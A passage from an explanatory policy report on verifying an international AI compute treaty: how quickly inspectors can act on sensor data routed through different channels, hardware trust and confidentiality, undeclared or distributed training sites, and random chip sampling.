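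Test-ban negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963, when seismic sensors could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. As Daley recounts in War on the Rocks, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They could not agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. With 20 to 30 false alarms a year, even seven inspections would run out in about four months.

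### Who receives the data first

The equipment could send sensor data directly to the inspectorate, to the inspectorate and the national authority at the same time, or only to the national authority, which would review the data before releasing it. The table shows when inspectors would enter the site, and how much of the run would be complete, if a meter detected Run B after one day.

| Route | Data reach the inspectorate | Entry with an automatic trigger | Entry after a state's accusation |
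|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transmission | Day 1 | Day 2 (14%) | Day 10 (68%) |
| Simultaneous copies | Day 1 | Day 2 (14%) | Day 10 (68%) |
| Release after one day | Day 2 | Day 3 (21%) | Day 11 (75%) |
| Release after one week | Day 8 | Day 9 (62%) | Day 17 (over) |

The estimate for the automatic trigger assumes that inspectors can enter at 24 hours' notice. An accusation still takes seven days to prepare, and access takes another two because the site is already declared.

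A faster meter would change these results very little. If it needed five minutes instead of a day, inspectors would enter one day earlier, while ending the national authority's week-long review would save seven days. Even in the slowest case, Run A would be only 23 percent complete when inspectors entered, so the route matters less for long runs.

Sending the host government a simultaneous copy of each message is as fast as direct transmission, and it lets the government see exactly what has left the country, which it will want to do. The government can object to a reading or offer an innocent explanation, but it can't hold the message back. There is little reason to exclude it from a message about its own territory unless the copy would warn a violator. Even then, the warning helps the violator less if the chips or logs already hold evidence that nobody can erase unnoticed.

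If the state controls the release of recordings, inspectors can wait much longer than a week for them. From February 2021, Iran let IAEA cameras continue recording at some nuclear sites but kept the recordings, which it promised to hand over only if the United States lifted sanctions. The agency still had not received them sixteen months later, when Iran removed 27 cameras in June 2022.

A government can also cut a direct link, but the inspectorate would notice immediately. A treaty could treat an unexplained loss of signal as an anomaly and allow a visit the next day. When data come through a ministry instead, inspectors can't easily tell whether a delay is due to obstruction or a slow office.

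Shavit's central server would discourage cutting the link, since a chip would stop until the server acknowledged its hash. Governments might reject this design because a fault in one foreign server could halt lawful work across a country. It would also not suit military clusters with no outside connection. For isolated sites, Shavit would store the hashes on the chips, but inspectors would then learn nothing until they visited.

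### Secrets and foreign hardware

Governments may want to review monitoring data before releasing it because it can reveal more than whether they are complying. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that even a series of simple usage reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI, though better analysis also makes the same data more useful to inspectors.

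Daley responds with a design requirement he calls filterability. The equipment should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectorate collected, kept and disclosed. He concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible against a state. Giving the government a simultaneous copy of every message would meet part of the requirement, because the government would have its own record.

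Power measurements are a useful test of his argument. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover a model's structure, its weights and users' text. A very detailed probe could help a thief. But their own method stayed almost as accurate when they kept only one reading in 256, and the facility meter in the simulations needed only two readings a second. Better detection doesn't always require more sensitive data, although a site's total power use would still reveal when it was busy.

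*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check and withhold everything else. Amodo provided the chip for Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, so it has a commercial interest in the field. The idea fits short runs well because a meter could immediately send an alarm and a hash of its readings, while the readings stayed in sealed storage at the site. Inspectors could examine the readings on arrival and use the hash to check that nobody had changed them.

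Each side would also have to trust the equipment. China may suspect that an American chip with reporting features also contains a way to spy on China or switch the chip off. The inspectorate can't rely on equipment that the host government built. Shavit warns that a chipmaker could help a developer by weakening the logging software, and recommends open designs for the security components so that every side can examine them.

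Separate devices avoid some of this distrust, because both sides can vet them and attach them to chips that neither side fully trusts. Simple devices are the easiest to vet. For example, a government could take apart several current probes from a batch and let the inspectorate choose at random which of the others to install. Vetting a modern AI chip this way would be far harder, because it has tens of billions of transistors.

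### Undeclared sites and training spread over many sites

Meters and taps can't detect a run at a site where nobody has installed them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* excludes undeclared computing from its scope, and most of the other equipment has the same limit. The chip register is the main exception. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, and inspectors could film the key machines in each one. The register would still miss chips sold before it began, though these matter less as newer chips get faster.

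Countries would therefore still need satellites and other intelligence to find hidden sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with such surveillance and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral agreements. They think a multilateral AI treaty should also protect this surveillance, which would be new.

Training spread over many sites is a different problem, because every site may be declared. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centers with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Run A would need 40 of them. If they were in several countries, each national authority would see only its own part of the run, which might look unremarkable. The inspectorate could recognize the whole run only if it promptly received data from all the sites, so one slow authority could prevent it from seeing the full pattern.

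Limiting the connections between chips is one way to prevent such runs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still answer text queries, but it could not exchange data fast enough to train efficiently with other groups. The MIRI draft allows such restrictions. They would suit a site that only serves finished models, but they would also prevent permitted large-scale training at any site where they were applied.

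Random sampling also works when a run is spread out, because the odds of finding it depend on its share of all registered chips, not on where its chips are. If the world had ten million chips and all of them saved snapshots, inspectors would need to sample about 115 to have a 90 percent chance of finding Run A, and about 29 for Run B. A run using 1,000 chips at 40 percent of peak speed would reach the MIRI draft's cap in about 29 days, and inspectors would need to sample about 24,000 chips for the same chance of finding it. At Shavit's estimate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, checking that sample would take 24 inspectors a year.
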